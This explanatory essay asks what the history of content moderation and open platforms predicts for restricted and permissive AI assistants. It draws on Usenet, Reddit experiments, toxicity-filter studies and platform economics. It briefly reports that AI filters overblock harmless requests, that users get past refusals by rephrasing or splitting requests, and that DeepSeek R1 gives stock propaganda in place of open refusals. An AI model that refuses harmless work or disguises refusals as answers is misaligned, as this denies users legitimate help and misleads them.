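# What the history of web filtering and moderated platforms predicts for restricted AI assistants

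## The two claims and what would count as evidence for them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer requests written in ordinary language. The companies that make them decide which requests they refuse, and broadly agree on refusing requests for bomb recipes and child abuse material. The disputes are about lawful material that some people don't want to see or don't want others to see, such as erotica, gore and cruel jokes. A *restricted assistant* is one whose maker blocks lawful as well as unlawful requests. A *permissive assistant* answers most lawful requests, including sexual, violent or offensive ones. A *refusal* is a reply that declines all or part of a request.

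People who argue about how much an AI assistant should refuse often cite the history of the internet, where companies have faced a similar choice since the first subscription services, such as AOL and Prodigy. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, for instance, compares OpenAI's relaxed attitude to adult erotica with the troubles of the social networks, and urges AI firms to take outside experts seriously. Two claims about that history recur in these arguments. The moderation claim is that moderated spaces win mainstream users, and the openness claim is that open platforms drive innovation. Both are slogans as they stand, and need to be made more specific before historical evidence could contradict them.

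### How a company restricts an assistant

Developers build some of the restriction into a model during training. They first train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it further on people's judgments about which answers are better. If those people prefer a refusal whenever a request is harmful, the model learns to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, also describes adversarial training, in which developers train the model to resist users' attempts to trick it. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the model has it.

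The closest precedent for training an assistant is a forum's customs, which regulars absorb and newcomers pick up. In *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann calls this norm-setting and lists it with exclusion, pricing and the organizing of posts as the basic techniques for running an online community. The comparison is loose, because customs influence the people who post, while training changes only the assistant.

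A developer can also add a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as violence or sexual content. It checks the user's request before the model receives it and the model's answer before the user sees it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such filters are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. An earlier tool of this kind is the *web filter*, software on a device or network that blocks pages by list, keyword or classifier. Both kinds of filter are prone to *overblocking*, the blocking of harmless material. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked OpenAI's moderation classifier from July to September 2025 and found that it flagged descriptions of television police dramas as violent.

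Age checks sort users rather than requests. The older kind, the age gate, is a page that asks for a birth date and accepts whatever the visitor types. ChatGPT already had extra safeguards for users who said at sign-up that they were under 18, and in January 2026 OpenAI added a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August, users who give an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a stricter version (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that this version does not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

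Age estimation also causes overblocking. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were given the filters meant for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults can prove their age by sending an identity document or a selfie to an outside firm, Persona, which deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate. It is less clear what adults get for doing so, since a planned mode that would allow erotica still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

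Usage policies have changed least from their older counterpart, the terms of service, and are usually part of a document with that name. For *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024. All 14 forbade users to get around the restrictions, and twelve made users liable for what the tool produced. Only five clearly explained how to appeal without legal action, and those appeals were mostly for people who had lost an account, not people whose request had failed.

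Developers combine these measures because each one lets some harmful requests through. A user can still sometimes get an answer by rephrasing a harmful request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps.

On forums and social networks the corresponding word is *moderation*, which means setting rules for what users post and enforcing them. Gao and colleagues found that the AI companies had modelled their policies on those of online communities, with two differences. Communities mostly take down posts after they appear, while an assistant's maker tries to stop the bad answer from appearing at all, a form of *pre-screening*, or checking every message in advance. Many of the AI tools also banned sexual and violent content outright, whereas online communities commonly let users set their own filters. So a typical restricted assistant of late 2024 was stricter than many of the moderated platforms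 whose success people cite in its favour.

### Three things people mean by "open"

People who call a service open may mean that its content rules are loose, so users can post or request nearly anything. They may also mean that outsiders can write applications for the service, or find new uses for it, without asking the owner. In software and AI, the word often means that the owner has published the code or, for a model, the weights. *Open weights* are model files that anyone can download, run and alter.

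The literature uses "open" as loosely as ordinary speech does. In *Managing Platform Ecosystems*, the economists Parker and Van Alstyne (2008) treat a platform as more open the fewer limits it sets on who may join, what they may build and how they may use it, which covers both content rules and freedom to build. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008), in *Opening Platforms*, are more careful and assess openness separately for each role on a platform. Under their scheme, Linux is open to everyone from end users to would-be owners, while Apple's phone system is open to users but closed to developers.

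The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI by four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that publishing a model's weights is not enough to meet this definition, because the training data and code may stay secret. A licence can also restrict these freedoms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) discusses models that anyone can download but nobody may lawfully use for certain purposes. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) analysed 98 concepts of openness. Even the hobbyists of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, disagree about what openness means, according to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026).

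This affects policy. Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that powerful companies lobby with claims for and against "open" AI while borrowing ideas from open-source software that don't fit AI.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model shows how far apart the meanings can be. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone can run it privately and build on it, but its content rules are tight on subjects sensitive in China. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) assembled about 10,030 English prompts on these subjects that R1 would not answer properly, after discarding any prompt that one of three other models judged unsafe. The behaviour persisted when they ran R1 on their own hardware. In 97% of these cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China rather than openly refusing, so a simple count of refusals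 would have missed nearly all of them.

Those prompts are a collection of failures, so their number doesn't measure how often R1 fails in ordinary use. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, though the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions.

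The reverse combination also exists. NovelAI, which customers use through a website, had almost no content moderation when Gao and colleagues looked at it, so its users had loose content rules without downloading a model.

The openness claim is mostly about the freedom to build things, which published code sometimes provides. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls this *generativity*, a system's capacity to produce unplanned uses through contributions from anyone. A company that lets its assistant write erotica has loosened a content rule, but evidence about Linux won't settle whether that also leads to inventions.

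### Versions of the claims that could turn out false

"Win" can mean having the most users, earning the most money or still existing in ten years. A platform can do one of these without the others. Parker and Van Alstyne explain why with a small model. Suppose a platform is worth *V* by itself and its owner opens a share *σ* of it to outside developers. The owner's direct sales fall to *V*(1 − *σ*). The developers' first round of output is *k*(*σV*)^*α*, where *k* measures how readily they can reuse what the owner has opened and *α* measures how efficiently they turn it into applications.

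With made-up values of *V* = 100, *k* = 1 and *α* = ½, an owner who opens a quarter of the platform keeps 75 in direct sales and gets 5 units of outside work. Opening all of it doubles the outside work to 10 but cuts direct sales to zero. The owner recovers part of the loss through a share of the developers' profits, so some openness can be profitable, but the platform on which outsiders build most may not be the one that earns most. Anyone testing the moderation claim therefore has to choose a measure of success before looking up which platform won.

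The claim would then be that, among services with similar offerings and prices, those with stricter content rules end up with more of the general public, earn more revenue or last longer. The title of media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's Techdirt essay, *Moderation Is The Commodity*, expresses the underlying idea. If moderation is what people are buying, they should choose it when they can, and a service that drops it should lose ordinary users. It would count against the claim if most people switched off a free filter, or if services with looser rules regularly grew larger than their stricter rivals.

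"Drive innovation" is also ambiguous, since it may mean inventing something first or spreading it widely. A testable version of the openness claim is that important new uses appear earlier, or reach more people, on services where outsiders can build without permission. The claim fails if the important uses came from inside closed companies. If outsiders invented them but only closed companies spread them, the claim holds for invention but not for spread, and its advocates would have to say which matters.

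That last case also shows that both claims can be true. Tinkerers on a permissive service may work out what a technology is for, and a stricter service then copies the idea and sells it to everyone else. Openness and restriction can also coexist in one product. A firm could download an open-weight model and build a very strict homework tutor for ten-year-olds, and Wikipedia lets anyone edit but moderates heavily. Developers can also have freedom to build on a platform that has an owner. In Parker and Van Alstyne's model, they can be better off on a platform whose sponsor makes them share their applications after a time than on an open standard that nobody manages.

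### Why the history is weak evidence

There are few contests between a strict service and a loose one, and fewer still with decent figures. If strictness made no difference and a coin toss decided each contest, the strict side would still have about a 19% chance (6 in 32) of winning at least four out of five. So even a record of four wins in five is quite compatible with luck.

Failed forums, including carefully moderated ones, are also rarely documented. If nine in ten of all forums had moderators, about nine in ten of the survivors would have them too, even if moderation had no effect on survival. A list of successful moderated sites is therefore not much use without a list of the ones that failed.

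Rules also seldom change alone. Elon Musk bought Twitter and announced a new moderation body, and two months after the announcement the company lost the council it already had, according to Tech Policy Press. Users who left then could have been leaving because of the new owner, the loss of the council, or something else. Prices and technology also change alongside rules, often in the same year.

Grimmelmann's best-known pair of cases can't separate the effect of moderation from other differences between the sites. In June 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* put up a "wikitorial", an editorial on the Iraq War that any reader could rewrite. Vandals filled it with pornography, and the newspaper closed it in under 48 hours. Wikipedia, which had supplied the idea and the technology, went on to thrive. Grimmelmann writes, "The difference is moderation." That is probably a large part of it, but Wikipedia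 also already had committed editors and asked them for facts, whereas the newspaper asked strangers to agree on an opinion about a war.

Better evidence comes from services that changed their rules and little else, or from people who could choose a filtered or an unfiltered version at the same price. Even in these cases, use of the *default*, the setting that applies to people who choose nothing, can be mistaken for a preference. *Migration*, the movement of users from one service to another after a change in rules, ownership or features, is informative only when there is some indication of which change made them leave.

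There are three competing explanations of the limited historical record. The first is that ordinary users and the businesses that want to reach them prefer moderated spaces, so restricted assistants will keep the mass market. The second is that new uses come from people who don't need anyone's approval, so the developers that restrict their assistants least will be the first to learn what assistants are good for. The third is that *gatekeepers* (outside parties a service depends on, such as app stores, card networks, advertisers and regulators) set the limits, whatever users prefer.

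The encyclopedia entry *Content Moderation* notes that companies moderate for commercial, moral or legal reasons. Gatekeepers make the moderation claim especially hard to test. If an app store removes the permissive service, its users move to the restricted one, and the figures look the same as they would if the public had wanted the restrictions.

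## The case that moderated spaces win mainstream users

Most people who open a discussion site want to read something interesting, and perhaps reply to it, without first picking through advertisements and insults. The case for moderation is that somebody has to do this sorting, and a service that does it well will attract more people than one that leaves it to the reader.

Grimmelmann defines moderation broadly, as whatever governs participation in a community so that members cooperate and don't abuse one another. This includes both banning users and putting good posts at the top. Moderators have to avoid both chaos and what Grimmelmann calls "the sterility of too much control", so this argument doesn't support deleting large numbers of harmless posts.

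Gillespie goes further in his Techdirt essay, *Moderation Is The Commodity*, arguing that moderation is itself what platforms sell. He says they constantly amplify some kinds of talk and remove others while presenting themselves as neutral. He makes the same point in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018). A review of that book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, restates the point in market terms, saying that social media firms offer both a place to speak and rules meant to make it pleasant, and that users may leave if firms curate too little.

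If every platform moderates, moderation can't explain why one beats another. Defining moderation broadly as organizing participation adds to the problem, because the definition also covers a ranking program that pushes angry posts to the top, and nearly any successful site then counts as moderated. Testing whether moderation wins users requires a measure that varies in degree between services, such as how strict their rules against abuse and spam are and how much effort they put into enforcing them.

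### How a forum loses its ordinary members

Abuse bothers some people more than others, and the least tolerant leave first. If a forum has 100 members who each post once a day, and five of them are abusive, one post in twenty is abusive. If 50 of the other members leave, the share rises to one in ten, even though the amount of abuse hasn't changed. Some people who could put up with one in twenty will then leave too.

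Newcomers see only the members who stayed and assume they are typical. If most newcomers dislike the tone, they don't come back and the forum shrinks. If enough of them like it, the forum keeps its size but becomes a place for people who enjoy fighting. Spam has much the same effect, except that a spammer has no interest in the conversation and can ruin thousands of forums as easily as one.

Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen's *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) shows some of this. They recruited 520 Americans, randomly assigned them to six private Reddit forums and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024. Of these participants, 331 wrote 5,819 comments in total and the rest wrote nothing. Weekly surveys also reached the silent members, whom studies of forum posts usually miss.

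People who never commented were more likely to find the discussions toxic and disrespectful. Among those who did comment, the ones who saw the discussions as toxic wrote more. The argument predicts both results, since a nasty atmosphere would silence some people and leave the discussion to others. But these perceptions were not randomly assigned, and some of the influence could run the other way, because people who feel left out of a conversation may judge it more harshly.

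As a remedy, the researchers reminded members of two of the six forums to stay civil and switched on Reddit's built-in spam and community controls there. They found no effect on the toxicity of comments or on how unevenly people took part. Paying members of two other forums $2 for each day they commented did make participation more even. Oswald and colleagues point out that the comments were mild to begin with, averaging 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and that removing bad comments might have done more than a reminder.

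### Usenet, a network nobody could moderate

Usenet began in 1980 as a discussion system linking university computers. It had no owner and no central machine. A user posted a message to a *newsgroup*, a board for one topic such as rec.arts.movies, on a local server. That server sent copies to neighbouring servers, which passed them on until the message reached every server carrying the group. A server's administrator could refuse to carry a group, but nobody could reliably remove a message from the whole network. A "cancel message" could retract a post, but anybody could forge one, so many administrators set their servers to ignore them.

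After a reorganization in 1987, most discussion took place in seven managed hierarchies, families of newsgroups whose names began with prefixes such as comp., rec. and sci. An eighth was added in 1995, and the group became known as the Big Eight. Anyone who wanted a new newsgroup there had to propose it, discuss it and win a vote. John Gilmore and Brian Reid created a separate hierarchy, alt.*, where anyone with the technical knowledge could start a newsgroup without a vote.

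The managed hierarchies had rules about which newsgroups existed, but most of their groups had no control over what people wrote. A minority were moderated, with volunteers pre-screening every post. The software e-mailed each submission to a moderator, who posted it if it was acceptable.

Usenet offered managed and unmanaged groups, with and without moderators, to the same users through the same software, which makes it a better comparison than most in internet history. The loosely run part was popular. Reid estimated in October 1993 that 3.3 million people read alt.sex, and two-thirds of servers carried it. The alt.binaries groups, used for exchanging files, later made up the largest hierarchy.

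Early Usenet had very little formal moderation and relied largely on custom to regulate behavior. It had 50 sites after its first year and 940 by 1984, mostly at universities, Bell Labs and technology companies. Each September a new class of students arrived, broke the customs and learned them from the regulars. From late 1993, AOL and other commercial services began connecting their customers. Newcomers then arrived all year, faster than the regulars could teach them, and the regulars named the period Eternal September.

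In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery in several thousand newsgroups. They posted a separate copy to each group, so a person who read ten groups saw the advertisement ten times. Users were furious but had no way to stop the next advertiser. Junk messages later overran many unmoderated groups.

Some users responded by adding moderation. In 1997 volunteers set up a moderated counterpart to alt.sex.stories, a group for erotic fiction, because advertisers and automated posters were filling the original. The volunteers wanted to be able to find the stories, which shows that people can want moderation without wanting a ban on adult material. In 1998 other users started Usenet II, a network that exchanged messages only between servers that kept its rules, but it never replaced the original Usenet.

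### Why the conversation moved elsewhere

Discussion on Usenet began to decline in the late 1990s, but traffic kept growing because users had learned to encode pictures, programs and films as text and post them in pieces. Between January 1998 and January 2008, daily messages rose about 18-fold and the amount of data about 260-fold. Every internet provider that offered the full service had to store its own copy of this data, much of it pirated, for a shrinking number of readers.

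Meanwhile, people could hold the same discussions on the web with just a browser. AOL announced in early 2005 that it would drop its Usenet service, citing the growth of blogs, chat forums and online conferencing. Microsoft began closing its newsgroups in 2010 and directed users to web forums.

Providers also faced legal pressure. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got several large providers to agree to shut off sources of child abuse images. Time Warner Cable stopped offering Usenet altogether, Sprint dropped the alt.* groups, and Verizon kept only the Big Eight hierarchies. Some observers suspected that the providers were glad of an excuse to end a costly service few customers wanted. AT&T and Verizon ended their remaining Usenet service in 2009.

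Not all of these causes explain why people left Usenet. The providers withdrew years after people had begun to leave, so their withdrawal can't have started the decline. The files made Usenet expensive to run, but most of them were in separate groups, so they probably didn't make people stop reading groups like rec.arts.movies. The remaining explanations are disorder and the attractions of the web.

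Disorder on Usenet and the convenience of the web are hard to separate as reasons people switched, because web forums were easier both to use and to moderate. A forum's owner could delete a message for everyone or ban the person who wrote it. Readers who only wanted to escape spam could have moved to the moderated newsgroups, which they already had the software to read, but many went to the web instead. Moderated newsgroups did have a drawback, since approval by e-mail was slow and a busy moderator could hold up an entire conversation. Disorder probably gave people a reason to leave Usenet, but convenience seems to have had more to do with where they went.

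A moderated forum can survive an "Eternal September", a large and sustained influx of new users. In May 2014 Reddit added r/nosleep, a moderated forum for original horror stories, to the list that every new user joined automatically. The forum had taken four years to reach 240,000 subscribers. That number doubled in less than a month and kept growing at that pace. The forum survived, but its growth is weak evidence of its appeal because many of the new subscribers had never chosen it.

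### Moderators on Slashdot and r/science

Slashdot, a news site for programmers and other technology enthusiasts, moderated without hiring a large staff. By 1999 its editors were choosing the stories and its users were rating the comments. Ratings moved a comment's score between −1 and 5, and readers could hide comments below a score they chose. Other users checked whether the ratings were fair. Low-rated comments stayed on the site, so readers could still choose to see everything.

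Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, asked whether such a system could separate good comments from bad ones quickly and consistently, and concluded that it could, with qualifications. Thousands of users moderated comments. The final scores were reasonably spread out, which helps readers tell comments apart, and users generally agreed that the ratings were fair. The main weakness was speed, because much of a conversation could pass before moderators had identified its best and worst comments.

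Slashdot shows that volunteers can moderate a large site to the satisfaction of its users. But there was no unmoderated Slashdot for comparison, so we can't tell whether moderation attracted those users.

J. Nathan Matias came closer to testing that with an experiment on r/science, Reddit's forum for discussing research, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators in 2016. In the month before the experiment, the moderators had removed roughly half of all comments by newcomers. Many forum owners worry that advertising such strict rules will scare people away, and a warning about abuse might also have encouraged some of it.

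For 29 days, Matias's software placed a message at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reproduces the wording. The message welcomed readers, listed what moderators would remove (jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice) and added, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators altered the forum's code so that they could not see which discussions carried the message, because knowing might have changed how they judged comments there.

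The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, reports that the message increased newcomer comments by 70% on average. It also raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules by about 8 percentage points. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019.

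Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of staying up, so moderators would keep about 53 of every 100 such comments and remove 47. With the message, the same discussions would attract about 170 newcomer comments, of which moderators would keep about 104 and remove 66. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages, but it suggests that the rules nearly doubled the number of acceptable comments from newcomers while giving moderators more to remove. Matias also warns that total removals may have risen.

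Matias's experiment on r/science is the best evidence here that visible rules attract people, but its scope is narrow. Moderators were at work in every discussion, with or without the message about the rules, so the experiment compared announced moderation with unannounced moderation. It didn't test r/science without moderators. Matias couldn't determine whether the message changed how people behaved or which people decided to comment. The experiment also measured comments rather than lasting membership, so some of the newcomers may never have returned.

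The r/science message may have had a different effect from the civility reminders in the political forums because r/science had much more rule-breaking to prevent, while the political forums were already polite. The r/science message also told readers that 1,200 people were enforcing the rules, and a notice may work mainly by showing that somebody is in charge.

### What people do when the rude posts disappear

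If people dislike abuse enough to avoid it, they might spend more time on a site once the abuse is gone. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, without needing permission from any platform. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers. The extension recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. Then, for six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group without notice.

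The extension scored each piece of text by predicting the share of human judges who would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. It hid anything that scored above 0.3, which was about 7% of what the three platforms would otherwise have shown. Hiding this text lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

People used the cleaner sites less. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 6.8%. On Twitter the change in time was too small to distinguish from chance, although people opened the site less often. They also saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter.

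Much of the lost time went to competitors. The estimates for the three filtered platforms, including the uncertain one for Twitter, add up to a loss of about 2.3 minutes a day. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites that the researchers tracked, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. This is a problem for the moderation claim, because the filtered platforms lost attention to sites that the extension did not filter.

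People can engage with abuse without enjoying it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment, an online survey of 4,120 people, in which some saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, though nobody paid them extra to do so. They rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they would want more money to read such posts again. By contrast, they found a post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version, and didn't ask for more money to read others like it. So time spent is a poor measure of whether people are glad they saw something, and a filter that treats swearing and hatred alike probably removes some things that users like.

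One finding does fit the account of how forums become hostile. People who saw less toxicity wrote less of it themselves, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so rudeness seems to spread partly through exposure.

Later experiments make it harder to generalize about how filtering affects the time people spend on a platform. Nextdoor, a network on which neighbours talk under their real names, tried two filters on 100,000 users each. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report that one filter, used in 2022, acted only after a member complained about a comment and reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%. Like Slashdot's moderators, it usually acted after many people had read the comment. The other, which began in November 2023, scored posts as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither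 filter changed how often people visited or how much they read and wrote, and neither reduced offensive posting.

Part of the reason may be that Nextdoor had little to filter. In the second trial, about one in 1,700 posts seen by users without the filter was offensive, by a stricter definition than the browser extension used. The trials could also have missed modest effects. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that the trials could reliably detect a change as small as 0.02 standard deviations. Because some people visit Nextdoor far more than others, that comes to about 7% of the average number of visits in the second trial, roughly the size of the drop in time on YouTube.

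The effect may also depend on the platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five ways of promoting more constructive posts or adding news, one of which also demoted toxic posts. Averaged over all five, daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Because most of these changes added or promoted material, they are a weaker test of moderation than hiding abuse. Still, the results show that making a feed less combative doesn't always reduce the time people spend on it.

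Filtering can harm the people it is supposed to help. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in an experiment with 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness rose by more than twice as much. Hiding the same proportion of harmless posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suspect that the filter removed signs of what people's friends and political allies were talking about. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around a topic. If that explanation is right, a filter harms users more among people they know than in spaces like Usenet.

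### Joining a place and spending time in it

The r/science message reached people who had not yet commented there, and more of them went on to comment. The extension experiments instead enrolled people who already spent a good part of their day on social media and had presumably accepted its rudeness. The sample didn't include people whom abuse had driven off Facebook years earlier. The extension also filtered only the participant's own screen, so it couldn't bring back friends who had left or encourage quiet ones to post. Moderation may therefore bring more people into a service while reducing the time established users spend there.

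Whether hiding toxic posts benefits a company depends on how many users it gains. If hiding them cut every user's time by 9.2%, as on Facebook, the company would need about 10% more users to make up the lost hours. To offset a 27% drop in advertisements seen, it would need about 37% more users, unless advertisers paid more to appear on cleaner pages. These estimates come from desktop computers and a small group of heavy users, so the real thresholds could be quite different. None of the experiments measured how many people would join.

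By 2024, 70% of American adults used Facebook, so to gain 37% more users there it would need nearly all of them. A small forum or a new service has far more people left to attract, so it can gain more by being pleasant to newcomers and has less to lose if its regulars spend a minute less there each day.

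## The case that open platforms drive innovation

When Apple began selling the Apple II computer in 1977, nobody at the company knew what people would do with it. Owners could write their own programs or load ones that strangers had written. In *The Future of the Internet*, Zittrain (2008) compares it with the first iPhone, which came out thirty years later and ran only the programs Apple had put on it. He argues that outsiders found many of the best uses of the computer and the internet because they didn't need permission to try. He also argues that the same freedom let in so much abuse that customers began to prefer locked products.

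### Uses nobody planned

Companies usually decide what to build by looking at what customers already want, which is hard to do for a product that doesn't exist yet. *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) gives the example of the spreadsheet. A firm studying the market for adding machines could easily have missed the demand for spreadsheets because the two products are so different, even though that demand seems obvious now. Personal computers didn't depend on such a firm noticing, because people who needed a program could write it themselves or pay somebody else to, and hobbyists wrote programs for fun.

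Most such attempts fail, so the argument depends on many people trying. Suppose a company has ten teams, each with a 1 in 20 chance of finding an important new use for its product. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If 1,000 outsiders each have only a 1 in 500 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. These figures are invented and assume that people try different things, but in practice outsiders often copy each other. *The Generative Pattern* (2008), a chapter of Zittrain's book, accepts that relying on many outsiders wastes effort and that a hierarchy is better at stopping bad ideas early.

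The chapter lists five qualities that make a system generative: it saves people a lot of work, adapts to many tasks, is easy to learn, is easy to get, and lets people pass on what they make with it to others who couldn't have made it themselves. A serious lack of any one of these usually undermines the others. Lego bricks are cheap, adaptable and easy to learn, but what a child builds with them has little practical use.

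The internet's designers made it adaptable mostly by limiting what its rules cover. Internet Protocol, the common rules for addressing and moving data, specifies very little about the wires underneath or the applications on top. Engineers could therefore add wireless connections, and Tim Berners-Lee could add the web, without changing the protocol. In 1995 the programmer Ward Cunningham built on the web by opening a site whose pages any visitor could edit, for a few hundred people who wanted to discuss programming. He called it a wiki, and it inspired the founding of Wikipedia six years later.

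The openness that matters here is the freedom to build on a platform, which doesn't require published code. Microsoft kept Windows' code secret, but anybody could write a Windows program and distribute it without asking. TiVo, a television recorder, ran on Linux, whose code is public, yet its owners could run almost nothing on it except TiVo's own software. By Zittrain's standard, Windows was therefore generative and TiVo wasn't.

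The evidence consists mostly of cases in which open platforms beat closed ones. Personal computers replaced dedicated word-processing machines, for instance, and the internet overtook subscription services such as CompuServe. But *The Generative Internet* also contains a counterexample. Game consoles are more closed than PCs, because a console maker such as Microsoft decides who may sell games for its machine. Yet Americans spent $5.8 billion on console and portable games in 2003 and only $1.2 billion on PC games, although piracy probably hid some of the playing on PCs.

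Openness let thousands of software companies try their ideas, but a few very large ones earned most of the industry's revenue. In 2004, more than half of the 23,311 American software companies had two to four employees. The 0.2% with more than 5,000 employees, about 47 firms, took around two-thirds of the revenue.

### How abuse sends people back to closed products

Computers that run programs from any source will also run viruses. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, infected 90% of one kind of Microsoft server within fifteen minutes. That autumn a researcher set up an internet-connected computer to look like a badly configured mail server. Spammers found it within ten hours. After 66 hours they had tried to send 229,468 messages through it to more than three million recipients.

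Zittrain argues that the underlying cause, more than poor security at Microsoft, was that users could install any program they liked. Some will install a harmful one by mistake, and they may then switch to a device that can't run unfamiliar programs at all. Each switch leaves independent programmers with one fewer customer and less reason to write for open machines. Open machines then become less useful and more people leave, much as a forum loses its more tolerant members after the least tolerant have gone.

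Zittrain, one of the best-known advocates of openness, agrees with the moderation claim about ordinary users, at least when they are frightened. He expected them to start preferring "some form of lockdown" if security got worse. He disagrees about what happens afterwards. If locked products only package ideas that people first tried on open ones, a market with only locked products would eventually run short of new ideas.

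One proposed remedy was a computer with two modes, a safe one for everyday work and an experimental one for unvetted programs, so that people could try new things without risking their tax records. *The Generative Pattern* adds that the right amount of freedom depends on the possible harm. A chemistry set that could make almost anything would be a wonderful way to learn, but a child could blow up the neighbourhood with it. Information technology can usually allow more experiments because its failures are less likely to injure anyone. By that standard, a ban on bomb recipes is easier for an AI company to justify than a ban on cruel jokes.

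### The outsiders who sold the internet

*Innovation from the Edges*, an essay by the economist Shane Greenstein in Communications of the ACM, looks at the firms that turned the internet into a business. In 1990, the internet seemed unlikely to become one. The National Science Foundation, the US agency that supported the network, let people develop noncommercial applications, most of which were hard to use. No American telephone company invested in a commercial internet or planned for one.

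Many of the companies that first sold internet connections had run bulletin boards, small dial-up services that the computing and telephone industries regarded as marginal. Thousands of internet providers eventually covered the United States. Netscape, which made an early web browser, brought together programmers from the University of Illinois, an experienced entrepreneur and a large venture capital firm. Greenstein calls this process "innovation from the edges". People with different ideas about what would sell could each try them without a central planner. Hardly any American corporate boards considered the internet a priority in 1994, but few could ignore it by 1998.

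Most of the investment went into adapting the technology to customers' needs, such as by connecting each region, designing web pages for shops and linking the network to banks' back offices. Comparatively little went into inventing the technology, and much of that work took place in universities with public money. The history is therefore better evidence for the spread of new uses than for their invention.

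The commercial internet also had rules, but they mostly restrained the owners of the network. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, required them to do business with the new internet providers. Standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force published their technical work and let anyone use it for any purpose. Without the FCC's requirement, a local telephone monopoly could have shut out the new providers. Freedom to build on a privately owned network may therefore need a regulator's protection, even though some people use "open" to mean "unregulated".

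Greenstein thinks the old telephone monopoly could not have achieved the same thing. That is plausible, but nobody can test it because there was only one commercial internet. The US had more commercial experiments than any other country, and Greenstein gives its policies much of the credit, but it also had a great deal of venture capital. Greenstein says that investors who believed the normal rules of business didn't apply to the internet funded many projects they should have avoided.

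### Access and control in handheld computers

Kevin Boudreau's 2010 study *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* measures how quickly new handheld computers appeared for each of 21 systems from 1990 to 2004. Handheld computers were then mostly pocket-sized organizers.

The owner of a handheld operating system could open it in two ways. It could grant access, letting other firms build devices that used the system while it kept control of it, as Palm did when it licensed its software to Handspring and Sony. Or it could also give up some control. Psion, a British maker of organizers, did something like this in 1998, when it moved its software into a joint venture with several mobile phone manufacturers.

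Boudreau found that granting more access to a platform sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up control as well had a further positive effect, about a tenth as large. If a closed system got two new devices a year, granting access could raise that to as many as ten, and giving up control would add fewer than one more.

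A likely reason is that access removes the main obstacle, since a firm can't make a device for a system it can't use. Giving up control mostly reassures firms that the owner won't change the terms later. That reassurance helps, but many firms will accept the risk without it if the market is large enough.

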